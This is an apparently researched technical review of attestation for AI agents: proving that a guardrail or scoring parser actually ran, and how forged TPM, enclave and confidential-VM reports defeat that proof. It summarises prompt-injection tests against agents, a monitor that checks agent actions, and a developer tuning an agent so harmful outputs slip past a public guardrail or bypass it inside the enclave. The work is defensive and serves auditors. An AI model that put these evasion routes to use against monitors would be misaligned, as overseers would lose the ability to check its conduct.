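In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest a guardrail, a trusted parser that screens an AI agent's messages and allows them or blocks them as unsafe. They want to catch a developer who advertises a guardrail and then leaves it out. The enclave measures the open-source guardrail at the start, and the developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret. For each message, the enclave produces a report with a hash of the user's request and the agent's response. The description includes no nonce, so an old response to the same request could still pass verification.

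Sokolov tested the binding between a TPM quote and a record of an AI agent's action. The TPM was an emulator, a program that imitates the chip. He extended stand-in measurements into PCRs 0 to 3, using PCR 3 for the model, and put a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce into the quote. An untampered quote passed, and he then tried three kinds of tampering. Each of the attacks in the two projects corresponds to one of the auditor's six checks:

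| Tampering | Tested by | Result | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one line of the guardrail | Jin and colleagues | Detected in 10 of 10 trials | Reference values |
| Change one random byte of the report | Jin and colleagues | Detected in 100 of 100 trials | Signature |
| Change the agent's response | Jin and colleagues | Detected in 100 of 100 trials | Binding |
| Extend a different model measurement | Sokolov | Detected | Reference values |
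| Reuse an old quote under a new nonce | Sokolov | Detected | Nonce |
| Present a forged outcome with a genuine quote | Sokolov | Detected | Binding |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a secure hash function or signature scheme should detect every one of these changes. A miss would have meant a programming error. The tests are still useful because such errors do happen, as in the software that accepted an empty caller-supplied field. But neither project tested an edited event log or an imitation TPM with a false certificate.

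Sokolov acknowledges several limits of his experiment. He used an emulated TPM, which provides no hardware protection and is controlled by whoever runs the computer. His verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the register values, but not the certificates that connect a key to a manufacturer. The action record was synthetic, and the "model" was a labelled hash that did not correspond to any model file. His labels for the results, such as "contested" for a register mismatch, are provisional until somebody tries them with a full verifier. He tested only one way for evidence to expire, and he has not yet published the data from the run.

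He would also need to use a different register on a real PC, where the firmware uses PCR 3 for the settings of add-in cards. The register would combine the model's hash with those measurements, so an auditor could not predict the final value without knowing the cards' settings.

### The price of a guardrail report, and what it covers

Jin and colleagues tested their system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages, in a Nitro enclave. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

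| Task | Without an enclave | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response, fact test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

These percentages are rough because the times varied widely within each test. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds on average, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a chatbot. The server cost 18.5 times as much, about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail and its operating system in memory. The increase is small for a company but more noticeable for a hobbyist.

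The enclave contained no language model. The agent sent its requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail used Llama Guard 3 the same way, so the model that decided whether a message was safe ran on somebody else's computer. The attestation report therefore covers the code that sent the question and acted on the reply, but not the model's weights. Jin and colleagues note that the attested code can check that it has reached the genuine service. The user still has to trust the service to run the model it advertises.

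A guardrail can also run exactly as promised and still miss much of what it should catch. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in these tests (a recall of 0.54). The other 46% would have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. About four in ten of Llama Guard 3's warnings were about safe content (a precision of 0.59). Loki caught 81% of the false claims, and 71% of the claims it labelled false were false.

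Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer could lower the first figure further by practising against a private copy until the agent's harmful messages get through. The agent is unmeasured, and if it can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, which would break the fourth premise. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, which the enclave does not execute. They warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

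### Reports that cover an agent's whole run

Three larger systems extend attestation to the model and the GPU. Two of them, Omega and KNOX, also check what an AI agent does. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a test environment for regulators, based on the EU AI Act's requirement that member states set up "regulatory sandboxes". *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents the third system, which lets a developer prove properties of a large model or dataset to a regulator or customer.

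| | Omega | PAL*M | KNOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU |
| What it measures | Platform software, GPU state, agent code, model, added data and policies | Models and datasets, during training and use | Starting software, model weights, and a plan and permissions for each prompt |
| What the report binds | The input, the user's policy, a nonce and the result | Properties of a model or dataset | Every action the agent proposed and every decision to allow or block it |
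| Reported cost | About 0.2 seconds per request after about 25 seconds of first measurements | Under 11% for common operations | Under 1%, excluding the cost of running in protected hardware |
| Security argument | Tamarin proof | Tamarin proof | Written analysis |

The costs are not directly comparable because each project measured something different. Tamarin is a tool for analysing protocols, like ProVerif.

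PAL*M uses an incremental multiset hash for datasets that are too large to hash again for every report. Software can update this hash one record at a time, and the result is the same whatever order the records come in. An auditor could use such a hash to check that a test used every question in a large set exactly once, even if the program read them in a random order.

Omega saves time by measuring once the parts that rarely change. In its tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Later requests can reuse these measurements, so each one needs only about 200 milliseconds for its own input and output. Omega makes up for the registers missing from AMD's reports with a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, at a privilege level the agents cannot reach. The user then does not have to rely on the cloud provider for the TPM.

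Bodea and colleagues proved that when a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system produced the result with the requested software. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are sound and that the connection to the store of approved software is secure. It therefore supports the sixth premise but assumes the first.

Omega also has a policy engine that checks each action before the agent takes it. The researchers tested it with five kinds of attack that hid malicious instructions in the text the agents read. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the engine and never with it, although blocking one kind depended on asking the user for confirmation. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that blocked them, which probably makes the engine look more effective than it is. The engine also did not fully restore the agent's normal performance. With one model,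 the agent made the right tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the engine running.

None of these figures comes from a test of the measured boot. The prototype lacks the privilege levels that are supposed to protect the virtual TPM, and the evaluation ran with the trusted boot switched off. The experiment is evidence about the policy engine and how long hashing takes, but not about whether an attacker could corrupt the measurements.

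KNOX goes furthest in recording verdicts. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a planning model turns the user's prompt into a list of expected actions. A monitor then compares each action that the agent proposes with the list, and adds both the action and its own decision to a chain of hashes:

`c_new = H(c_old || position || measurement of the entry)`

This is the extend operation with a position number added. Ordinary software in the virtual machine calculates the chain, and a single signed hardware report covers its last value and a hash of how the entries connect. A long run therefore needs only one report, which took about 4 milliseconds. KNOX's checks and records added between about 18 and 53 milliseconds in total to tasks that lasted from 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. The added time is below 1% partly because the tasks are slow. It excludes the overhead of the protected hardware,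 which Duddu and colleagues estimate at below 7% from other researchers' benchmarks.

Most of the monitor's decisions are exact comparisons of hashes, and these made no errors in the tests. When the question is whether an action complies with a privacy law, the monitor asks a language model instead. The judge was always Qwen3.5-9B, but its accuracy depended on which model played the agent:

| Agent | Violations blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
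|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The same judge, with the same hash, let through nearly a fifth of one agent's violations and none of the other agents'. Approving a judge's hash after testing the judge on one model's outputs is therefore risky if it will judge another model's. KNOX does measure the judge's weights inside the protected hardware, which Jin and colleagues' system could not do for Llama Guard 3.

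KNOX also illustrates how hard it is to build a complete chain. The monitor observes which tools an agent calls, but not the requests a tool makes to the operating system while it runs. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden requests to the operating system, and adding filters in the Linux kernel stopped the rest. But the hardware's registers record how the virtual machine started, and KNOX installs the filters later, separately for each prompt. The report shows which filters the plan required but does not directly show that the kernel applied them. Duddu and colleagues suggest extending one of Intel's runtime registers with the filters and leave this for future work.

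### Checks inside a single program

"Attestation" does not always involve measurement by hardware. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose AI agents send each other requests. Before an agent acts, software compares its model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. These checks stopped every attempt to swap the model, whereas no attempts were stopped without the defences. The share of altered system prompts that were stopped rose from 27% to 100%.

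The whole simulation runs in one process, so the program that performs the check also holds the information it is checking. Nguyen and Husain say that the checks are comparisons and hashes, "not signed reports", and that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party makes the measurement. That is reasonable for a simulation meant to compare defences. Their released software package does use signed reports in a standard token format, but the 100% figures come from the simulation and don't show whether the checks would catch a developer who runs an altered model and reports the approved one.

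### Who owned the hardware

In all these experiments, the attackers changed files, messages or the text that an agent reads. None tried to copy an attestation key out of a chip or alter protected memory. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and acknowledge that side channels remain a concern. Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the code and protect the keys. Schnabl and colleagues say their design should resist physical attackers because the enclave's memory is encrypted, but they did not test this.

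How much this gap matters depends on where the server is. A developer who rents a Nitro enclave never touches the machine, so falsifying a report would require AWS's help or a flaw in its system. A developer who buys an Intel or AMD server and keeps it on its own premises can open the case, even though it is the party under audit. The measured costs and delays would still be a useful guide there, but the successful detections would not, because the hardware in those tests was on the auditor's side. An auditor who wants to rely on these prototypes should therefore insist on a server that the developer does not control.

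## Attacks on the hardware and firmware that make the measurements

The prototypes were designed on the assumption that the TPM, the processor and the first firmware could be trusted. Other researchers have attacked these parts on real machines, in some cases with equipment costing less than $50. A successful attacker can make a false report pass all six of the auditor's checks, because the checks rely on values that the hardware and firmware supply. The attacks mainly break three of the six premises: that the chain of measurements is complete, that nobody has copied the attestation key, and that nothing altered the parser after it was loaded.

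### Firmware that reports a false hash

On many machines, the first code that runs reports its own hash, so an altered version can report a false one. Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues demonstrated this on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop in *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013). They changed 51 bytes of the first-stage firmware, and the altered version sent the TPM the measurements of a clean one. In the toy example, the altered firmware would have a true measurement of 13 but send 12, so the register could still end at 51 whatever the firmware did to the programs after it.

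The attack required no special equipment. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers got their code onto the chip through a flaw in the firmware's update process. Under the specification, only the manufacturer may change the first code, but Butterworth and colleagues report that every version they had seen was in rewritable firmware. They also built malware that survived an attempt to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy.

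One remedy for compromised measuring firmware is to time it while it computes a checksum of itself. Malicious code has to do extra work to produce the right checksum, so it takes longer. Researchers got this working in a real manufacturer's firmware. Machines whose hardware measures the first code to run avoid the problem.

### Registers that lose their history

Software is not supposed to be able to clear PCRs 0 to 15 without a restart, but Han and colleagues found that on some machines it could do so by exploiting sleep. The TPM loses power during sleep, so it must save its registers first and restore them afterwards. Software could make the registers come back empty, then fill them with the approved measurements from the machine's own event log.

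Suppose the developer's server has run the altered parser, so the toy register holds 52. After the sleep, the register holds 0, and extending it with 12, 30, 45 and 8 brings it to 51. The TPM then signs a genuine quote for a sequence of measurements that doesn't match what the server ran.

The attacker needs administrator rights but no physical access, and a developer has those rights on its own server. Han and colleagues tried the attack on 11 combinations of computer and TPM. It cleared the registers on all six combinations with TPM 2.0 and on none of the five with the older TPM 1.2. One Dell model was vulnerable only with the newer TPM. On one of the six, a Gigabyte board, the forged history did not match the real one because the log listed measurements that the firmware had never sent to the TPM.

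The cause was a gap in the specification. A TPM 1.2 that wakes with no saved state to restore stops working until the machine restarts. The TPM 2.0 specification relied on the firmware to take "corrective action" but neither required this nor explained how. Each manufacturer therefore had to fix its own firmware. Intel and Dell were preparing updates when the paper appeared, and the researchers had also informed Gigabyte and Asus. They recommended that TPM 2.0 adopt the older behaviour.

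An auditor should be able to detect the attack by comparing the reset counter in quotes from before and after the test, but with only one quote, the auditor could not tell the attack from an ordinary restart. A server that scores tests does not need to sleep, and some firmware has a setting that disables this kind of sleep.

A dynamic launch, which is supposed to free the auditor from relying on the start-up software, still relies on a small amount of software, and one mistake in it can falsify the record. Han and colleagues also exploited such a mistake in tboot, an open-source program that performs dynamic launches on Intel processors. Tboot left some of its writable data unmeasured, including values that determine which code runs next. By changing these values before the machine slept, the researchers could forge registers 17 to 19 after it woke. The attack worked on four of their test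 set-ups, with both versions of the TPM, because the mistake was in tboot. The tboot project accepted their patch. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska had earlier found a flaw in the module that Intel signs for these launches.

### The TPM's keys and its wiring

Many computers use the TPM to protect the key to an encrypted disk, and the TPM releases that key only when the registers hold approved values. An attacker who steals the disk key can read the disk and perhaps find the secret test questions, but cannot use the key to sign a report. To forge a report, an attacker needs the attestation key or a way to change what the TPM records.

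*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi et al., 2020) recovered signing keys by timing how long TPMs took to sign. On an Intel firmware TPM, this took about 1,300 observations and less than two minutes. On a separate STMicroelectronics chip, which had passed a formal security certification, it took fewer than 40,000 observations. The paper also demonstrated the attack over a network, against a VPN server that used its TPM to prove its identity. The same leak could let a developer forge quotes if the attestation key used an affected signature scheme. Both manufacturers released firmware updates, but these do not help if someone has already copied the key.

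*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that extracts everything held by AMD's firmware TPM, which runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. With about $195 of equipment and two to three hours of physical access, the researchers disturbed that processor's power supply until it ran their code, then extracted a chip-unique secret that decrypts the TPM's stored data. Anyone who has this secret can repeat the extraction in about 15 minutes by reading the data from the motherboard again.

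Jacob and colleagues used the attack to unlock an encrypted disk and did not forge a report. But forgery should be possible, because the attack exposes private keys regardless of what the registers hold, normally including the attestation key. The attack presumably exposes the endorsement key too, which would also let the developer get new attestation keys certified.

AMD cannot easily fix this on the affected chips, because a fix requires changing the hardware or the code permanently built into it. The researchers expected such changes in the next generation of processors at the earliest. They verified the attack on a laptop and two desktop set-ups, but not on servers, which more often have a separate TPM. The underlying power-supply attack, however, came from earlier work on AMD's server processors.

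A separate TPM has a different weakness, the wiring between it and the processor. Jacob and colleagues describe work by Winter and Dietrich, who showed that an attacker can listen to these wires with fairly inexpensive equipment. Listening can reveal a disk key as the TPM releases it, but not the attestation key, which never leaves the chip. Winter and Dietrich also defeated the chain of measurements by interfering with the traffic. A developer who could do this might replace the altered parser's 9 with an 8 on its way to the TPM, and a genuine TPM would then sign 51.

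Microsoft advises users to protect the disk with a PIN as well as the TPM, so that an attacker cannot unlock it just by intercepting signals on the wires. The PIN does not help an auditor, since the developer knows it and the quote does not depend on it. For private keys, Jacob and colleagues prefer a separate TPM, because they knew of no attack that had extracted the full contents of one. That preference is reasonable for a server in a locked room, but neither type of TPM gives the auditor much protection if the developer can reach the wires.

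### Confidential virtual machines and tampered memory

A confidential virtual machine keeps its data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts the data it stores there. Attackers have exploited this arrangement through memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so software can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. They have also used interposers, which are small devices between the processor and a memory module that can observe or redirect the traffic.

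| Attack | Physical access and cost | Hardware | Effect on reports | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation broken | A check for aliases at start-up |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | An active interposer, under $50 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys within reach | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | A passive interposer, about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation key extracted | Intel: out of scope |
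| TEE.fail, October 2025 | A passive interposer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel reports forged | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

In the BadRAM attack, a modified memory module reports more capacity than it has, and the extra addresses become aliases for existing memory. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, this lets an attacker manipulate remote attestation on AMD's hardware, and so change a supposedly secure virtual machine without detection. On Intel SGX and TDX, the attack revealed only patterns of memory access.

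AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says that an attacker needs only administrator-level software, not physical access, if the memory module does not comply with the standard. AMD rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs high privileges. The score understates the risk for an auditor, because the developer of the safety test already has those privileges on its own server.

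According to the slides for *BadRAM* (2025), AMD has added a start-up check for aliases, which Intel's server products already had. The slides also raise the question of what happens if the memory changes after the check. Battering RAM's interposer actively creates aliases, and Intel confirms that the interposer can read and write SGX-protected memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to a report of a physical attack of this kind and announces no mitigation. The researchers behind WireTap told The Hacker News (2025) that SGX and SEV are both "easy to break using memory interposition".

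WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. They exploit the processor's deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who learns to recognise the encrypted values can work out what an enclave is doing, including which secret key it is using. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key this way.

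*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer servers. The researchers extracted the processor-specific key that Intel hardware uses to certify its attestation keys, from a fully updated machine that Intel's service gave its top status, "UpToDate". With that key, they could certify their own attestation key and sign any SGX or TDX report. They demonstrated this by forging a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification as "UpToDate", according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

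A developer with such a key would not need to run the approved parser, or even a confidential virtual machine.

The attack also defeated GPU attestation, without extracting a key from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a valid NVIDIA report from another computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. They did this with two applications, including a front end for a language model, which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. PAL\*M and KNOX, the prototypes that combine Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU, would probably have the same weakness on a server that the developer can open.

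On AMD's hardware, TEE.fail extracted only a signing key belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the chip's own key, so it did not forge an AMD report. Stealing such a key could be just as damaging as forging a report if a parser attests its signing key once and then signs every permit with it.

One stolen key can also compromise many machines. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers all share a master key inside their enclaves. They took a key from one server and used it to obtain the master key. An auditor should therefore avoid designs in which scoring servers share a signing key.

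A more recent paper, *Fabricked* (2026), describes a different attack on AMD SEV-SNP. AMD's security processor sets up a table in memory that is supposed to keep the hypervisor out of confidential virtual machines. The attack diverts some of the data on its way to that table, so the table fails to block the hypervisor. The researchers forged attestation reports and also ran a virtual machine in debug mode. The report did not show this, so a verifier could not reject it. A developer that owns the server also controls its hypervisor.

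### Why vendors leave physical attacks out

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view and plans no firmware updates, according to the forum post on physical integrity. A vendor's threat model lists the attackers a product is meant to resist. An attack outside the model may be real and repeatable, but the vendor does not consider it a failure of the product.

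The exclusion follows partly from an engineering choice. The earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To support up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption and gave up protection against an attacker who replays old memory contents. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot change this by updating current processors, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. The BadRAM slides list two lasting remedies. One is stronger encryption, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is memory built into the processor package, which limits how much memory a server can have.

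The choice makes sense for cloud computing, the main market for these products. The cloud provider guards the building, and the technology protects customers against compromised software and remote intruders. The vendors therefore assume that someone trustworthy controls physical access. The auditor cannot assume this when a developer keeps the server on its own premises.

Advertising can obscure which attacks a vendor's threat model covers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" about what the technology protects against, and contrasts the vendors' threat models with NVIDIA's claim to protect against people with physical access. An auditor should therefore rely on the threat model rather than the product page.

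The exclusion also affects how auditors learn of problems. According to the forum post, Intel issued no entry for TEE.fail in the public register of vulnerabilities. An auditor who checked only that register and the "UpToDate" status would have seen nothing wrong.

These experiments do not show how often anyone forges a report in practice. An attack experiment can prove that a guarantee fails under stated conditions, but the researchers choose and own the machines and take as long as they need. Han and colleagues' six vulnerable machines are not a random sample of computers with a TPM 2.0. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

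The lack of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for stolen laptops, because a passive interposer leaves no trace in the report and a developer who attacks its own server creates no victim who might complain. Cost is probably a better guide to the risk. Earlier work put the price of this kind of equipment at around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues brought it below $1,000 with second-hand parts. That price would deter few companies that could afford to train a large model.

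### Defences against an owner with a motive

Updates have closed several of these flaws, so an auditor can require recent firmware, but a machine that is already compromised may report a false version. After the sleep attack, software can set PCR 0 to the value that patched firmware would produce. Someone who has copied an attestation key can write any version number into a quote. A version check is therefore reliable only if it uses evidence the attacker could not have forged, such as a certificate for a new key from an authority that tested the TPM after the update. Even that would not stop TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine.

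When a manufacturer or certificate authority revokes a key, it withdraws its support for the key, and verifiers reject any report that depends on it. Revocation limits the damage once somebody discovers a theft, but a developer that has extracted its own server's key has no reason to report it. Recovery is not straightforward either. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asks how an owner replaces a leaked processor key, how long this takes, when verifiers start rejecting the old key, and whether the owner could combine the procedure with a physical audit and a lock. An auditor should settle these questions with the manufacturer before relying on a particular machine. With AMD's firmware TPM, replacing the keys is not enough because nobody can change the chip secret that protects them, so the only safe course is to stop accepting that chip.

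Several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify that a machine is in a secure data centre. A stricter approach is to list individual processors known to be in secure data centres and have verifiers reject all others. Such a list also blocks reports relayed from unlisted machines. It would not help if the listed processor were in the developer's own building, where the developer could attach an interposer to it.

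The most direct defence is therefore to keep the server where the developer cannot reach it, either in a cloud provider's data centre or on premises that the auditor supervises. If the responses are too sensitive to leave the developer's building, the server could stay there in a locked cage that only the auditor can open.

Some of these attacks work so quickly that occasional inspections would not be enough. Tamper-evident seals could cover the time between visits, as long as they protect the memory modules, the TPM's wiring and the firmware chip as well as the case. The auditor would also have to apply them before the developer first has access to the machine. Jacob and colleagues point out that an attacker could extract the chip secret before a computer reaches its user, and would then only need to read the stored data later. For the same reason, the auditor should be the one to buy the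 server and its memory. A seal shows only that somebody opened the machine, so the auditor also needs a rule that a broken seal invalidates every verdict since the last inspection.

A final option is to use several manufacturers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, but to require matching reports instead of letting each reader choose one. The developer could score the same 1,000 responses on an Intel server and an AMD server at little extra cost. The auditor would accept the score only if both reports were valid and gave the same hashes and verdict. If the auditor believes there is a 10% chance that the developer can forge each report, and the two risks are independent, the chance that it can forge both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

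The risks are probably not independent, because interposers work on both manufacturers' servers and a developer that had learned to attack one would find the other easier to attack. If every developer able to forge one report could also forge the other, the chance of forging both would stay at 10%. An Intel report for the processor and an NVIDIA report for the GPU give less assurance than two independent reports would, because the TEE.fail attack used a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer.

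## What running services show about checking measurements

Moving the scoring server to a cloud provider's data centre keeps the developer away from its wiring, but the auditor still has to know which register value to expect. In the toy example, 51 identifies the approved parser only because somebody calculated it from four approved measurements. On real machines, the approved measurements are hard to obtain and keep changing.

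### Why nobody has a list of good values

Suppose the server's manufacturer releases a firmware update, and the firmware's measurement changes from 12 to 14. The boot loader, kernel and parser stay the same, but the toy register now goes through 14, 27 and 32 and ends at 30. An auditor who expects 51 would reject a server running the approved parser. A real PC records the firmware's measurement in a separate register, PCR 0, so only that register would change, but the auditor would still need its new value.

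The number of valid values grows quickly. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* describes a company whose machines use three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three start-up file systems. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five. Boot settings multiply the number again. The same machine can also produce different values on two start-ups, because its drivers and devices do not always start in the same order.

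Manufacturers could solve much of this by publishing the measurements of each firmware release. The Trusted Computing Group and the IETF have defined formats for doing so, and RFC 9683, an IETF document on network devices with TPMs, requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values. But nothing forces manufacturers to comply, and most do not, according to Unmitigated Risk. Outsiders can't always work out the values themselves. Dell puts proprietary settings into PCR 6 in an undocumented format, and Intel requires a non-disclosure agreement before it will reveal how its Boot Guard feature measures code. As of April 2026, no public database of known-good values existed.

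### How operators cope

Most organisations build their own list of reference values by starting a machine they believe is clean and recording its register values. This is risky for an auditor, because if the developer had already altered the machine, its values would become the approved ones.

An operator who has all the software can also predict the values by hashing each file and applying the extend formula, as in the toy example. Prediction works well for a kernel or a parser, but badly for firmware whose measurements the manufacturer doesn't explain.

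The operator then has to decide how strictly to compare:

| Method | What the verifier checks | After a software update | Weakness for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Register values against a fixed list | Reports fail until the list changes | Practical only when one party controls the whole image |
| Event-log policy | Each logged measurement against a rule | One log entry changes | Requires knowledge of each manufacturer's log format |
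| Signed baseline | Whether a trusted key has signed the values | The key's holder signs new values | The holder can approve anything |
| Identity only | Whether the TPM is a known one | Nothing changes | Gives no evidence about the software |

Event-log policies are popular because they require approving each measurement rather than every combination of measurements. The company with 72 combinations has only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 different measurements to approve. If its five hardware models differ only in their firmware, it has 24 measurements to approve instead of 360 combinations. The verification services of Intel, Google and Microsoft all check properties of the log and do not compare final register values with a list.

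As Wisehart (2026) describes in *Remote Attestation*, a company can have the TPM lock a machine's disk key until the registers hold approved values, but a firmware update then locks the company out. Signed baselines prevent this. The company sets the TPM to accept any values that a chosen key has signed, and either the machine itself or a central authority can hold that key. In the safety test, the organisation that wrote the test could hold the key, but the server and the developer must not, because they could sign 52.

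A signature also remains valid after the version it approved has been replaced. AWS lets customers check a signing certificate instead of an exact hash, but warns that old images signed with the same certificate will still pass. To exclude them, the customer has to create a new certificate and update the images and the policy. Otherwise, a developer could go back to an old parser with a known scoring error and still satisfy the auditor.

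An auditor may check the wrong register because it is convenient. Google Cloud recommends that policies that check register values use stable registers, such as PCR 0 or PCR 7. Those describe the firmware and the secure boot policy, so an auditor who checked only them would not learn which parser ran.

For the safety test, the auditor could require an exact match for the image that contains the parser and apply log rules to the firmware underneath. According to Unmitigated Risk, most organisations will probably mix methods in this way. It is still a lot of work, and Wisehart calls measuring every step of the boot on every machine "a tremendous undertaking".

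### What a cloud provider's registers cover

Cloud providers simplify the auditor's list by controlling the early part of the boot themselves. In AWS's NitroTPM, for example, PCR0 and PCR1 are constant, so they carry no information about the first code AWS runs.

For the rest, AWS offers a fixed image called an Attestable AMI. The image's boot program contains hashes of the software it may load, and it won't load anything that doesn't match them. PCR4 records the boot program and PCR12 records the settings passed to it. An auditor who has approved the image therefore needs to check only two values to cover the code that the virtual machine starts.

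Those two values are only as good as AWS's word. AWS controls the first code and the virtual TPM, and its hypervisor signs the attestation document. Other arrangements give the provider less control:

| Service | Where the measurements of the kernel and parser are kept | Whom the auditor has to believe about them |
|---|---|---|
| AWS NitroTPM | AWS's virtual TPM | AWS |
| Google Cloud with AMD SEV | Google's virtual TPM | Google |
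| Google Cloud with AMD SEV-SNP | Google's virtual TPM, although AMD's processor measures the virtual firmware | Google |
| Google Cloud with Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | Intel, and Google for the firmware |
| Azure with AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine | AMD, and Microsoft for the layer that contains the TPM |

Google Cloud calls the first of its three options software attested and the last hardware attested. With Intel TDX, an attacker who took over Google's hypervisor could not forge a report, because the registers are in hardware that Google doesn't control. The auditor still relies on Google for the virtual firmware. The TDX module measures this firmware, which then helps measure the next stage. Google publishes a signed statement of the firmware's expected hash, which gives the auditor a reference value. A matching hash shows that the firmware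 is Google's, but not that it measures the next stage accurately.

Azure's approach is between the two. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) explains that the virtual TPM runs in a small privileged layer inside the confidential virtual machine, and that AMD's processor measures this layer. The auditor can check which version of the TPM software holds the registers, as in Omega, but someone still has to review that software.

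It is reasonable to trust a cloud provider's signature when the provider has no interest in the score. A developer who rents a server from AWS cannot ordinarily make AWS's hypervisor sign a false score. But if Google tested one of its own models on Google Cloud, it would control the virtual TPM, and the report would be little better than a self-report. Using Intel TDX or another company's cloud would help. Commercial ties can also weaken a provider's independence. For example, AWS sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, so a regulator might want more evidence for Claude's score than AWS's signature.

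The choice of verifier raises the same question. Google offers its own verification service and also lets customers use Intel's or build their own. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial AI service, Model Vault Encrypted, that sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, so Cohere does not check itself. But on Intel hardware, Intel both vouches for the chip and evaluates the evidence. An auditor with the resources to run a separate verifier avoids this overlap.

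### Private AI services that publish their software

Several companies now run AI models on users' data in hardware that is supposed to keep the company itself from reading the data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, compares four of them: Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing, Google's private AI service and Tinfoil. All four are in production, and they follow a similar pattern:

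1. The company builds a software image and gives outsiders a way to check it, through a transparency log, access to the source code, or both.
2. A server starts the image in protected hardware, which measures it.
3. The user's app asks the server for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the report is acceptable, the app opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected hardware and sends the user's request.

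This pattern avoids much of the reference-value problem because one company controls the image and decides when to change it. The app checks the measurements, so ordinary users don't need to know what a register is. An auditor can follow almost the same steps as the app without seeing any user's data.

The transparency log is meant to stop the company from secretly running different software for particular users. Without the log, the company could run a special version for one journalist and give that journalist's app a matching reference value. If the app accepts only versions in the public log, the company has to publish any special version there, where researchers can find it and nobody can remove it unnoticed.

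A version can be logged without being good. Suppose the developer in the safety test logged both the approved parser, 8, and the altered one, 9. An app that accepted any logged version would accept both. Logging deters a company that fears exposure only if somebody inspects new entries. The auditor should therefore accept only 8 and use the log to see what else the developer has released.

### Matching the source code to the hash

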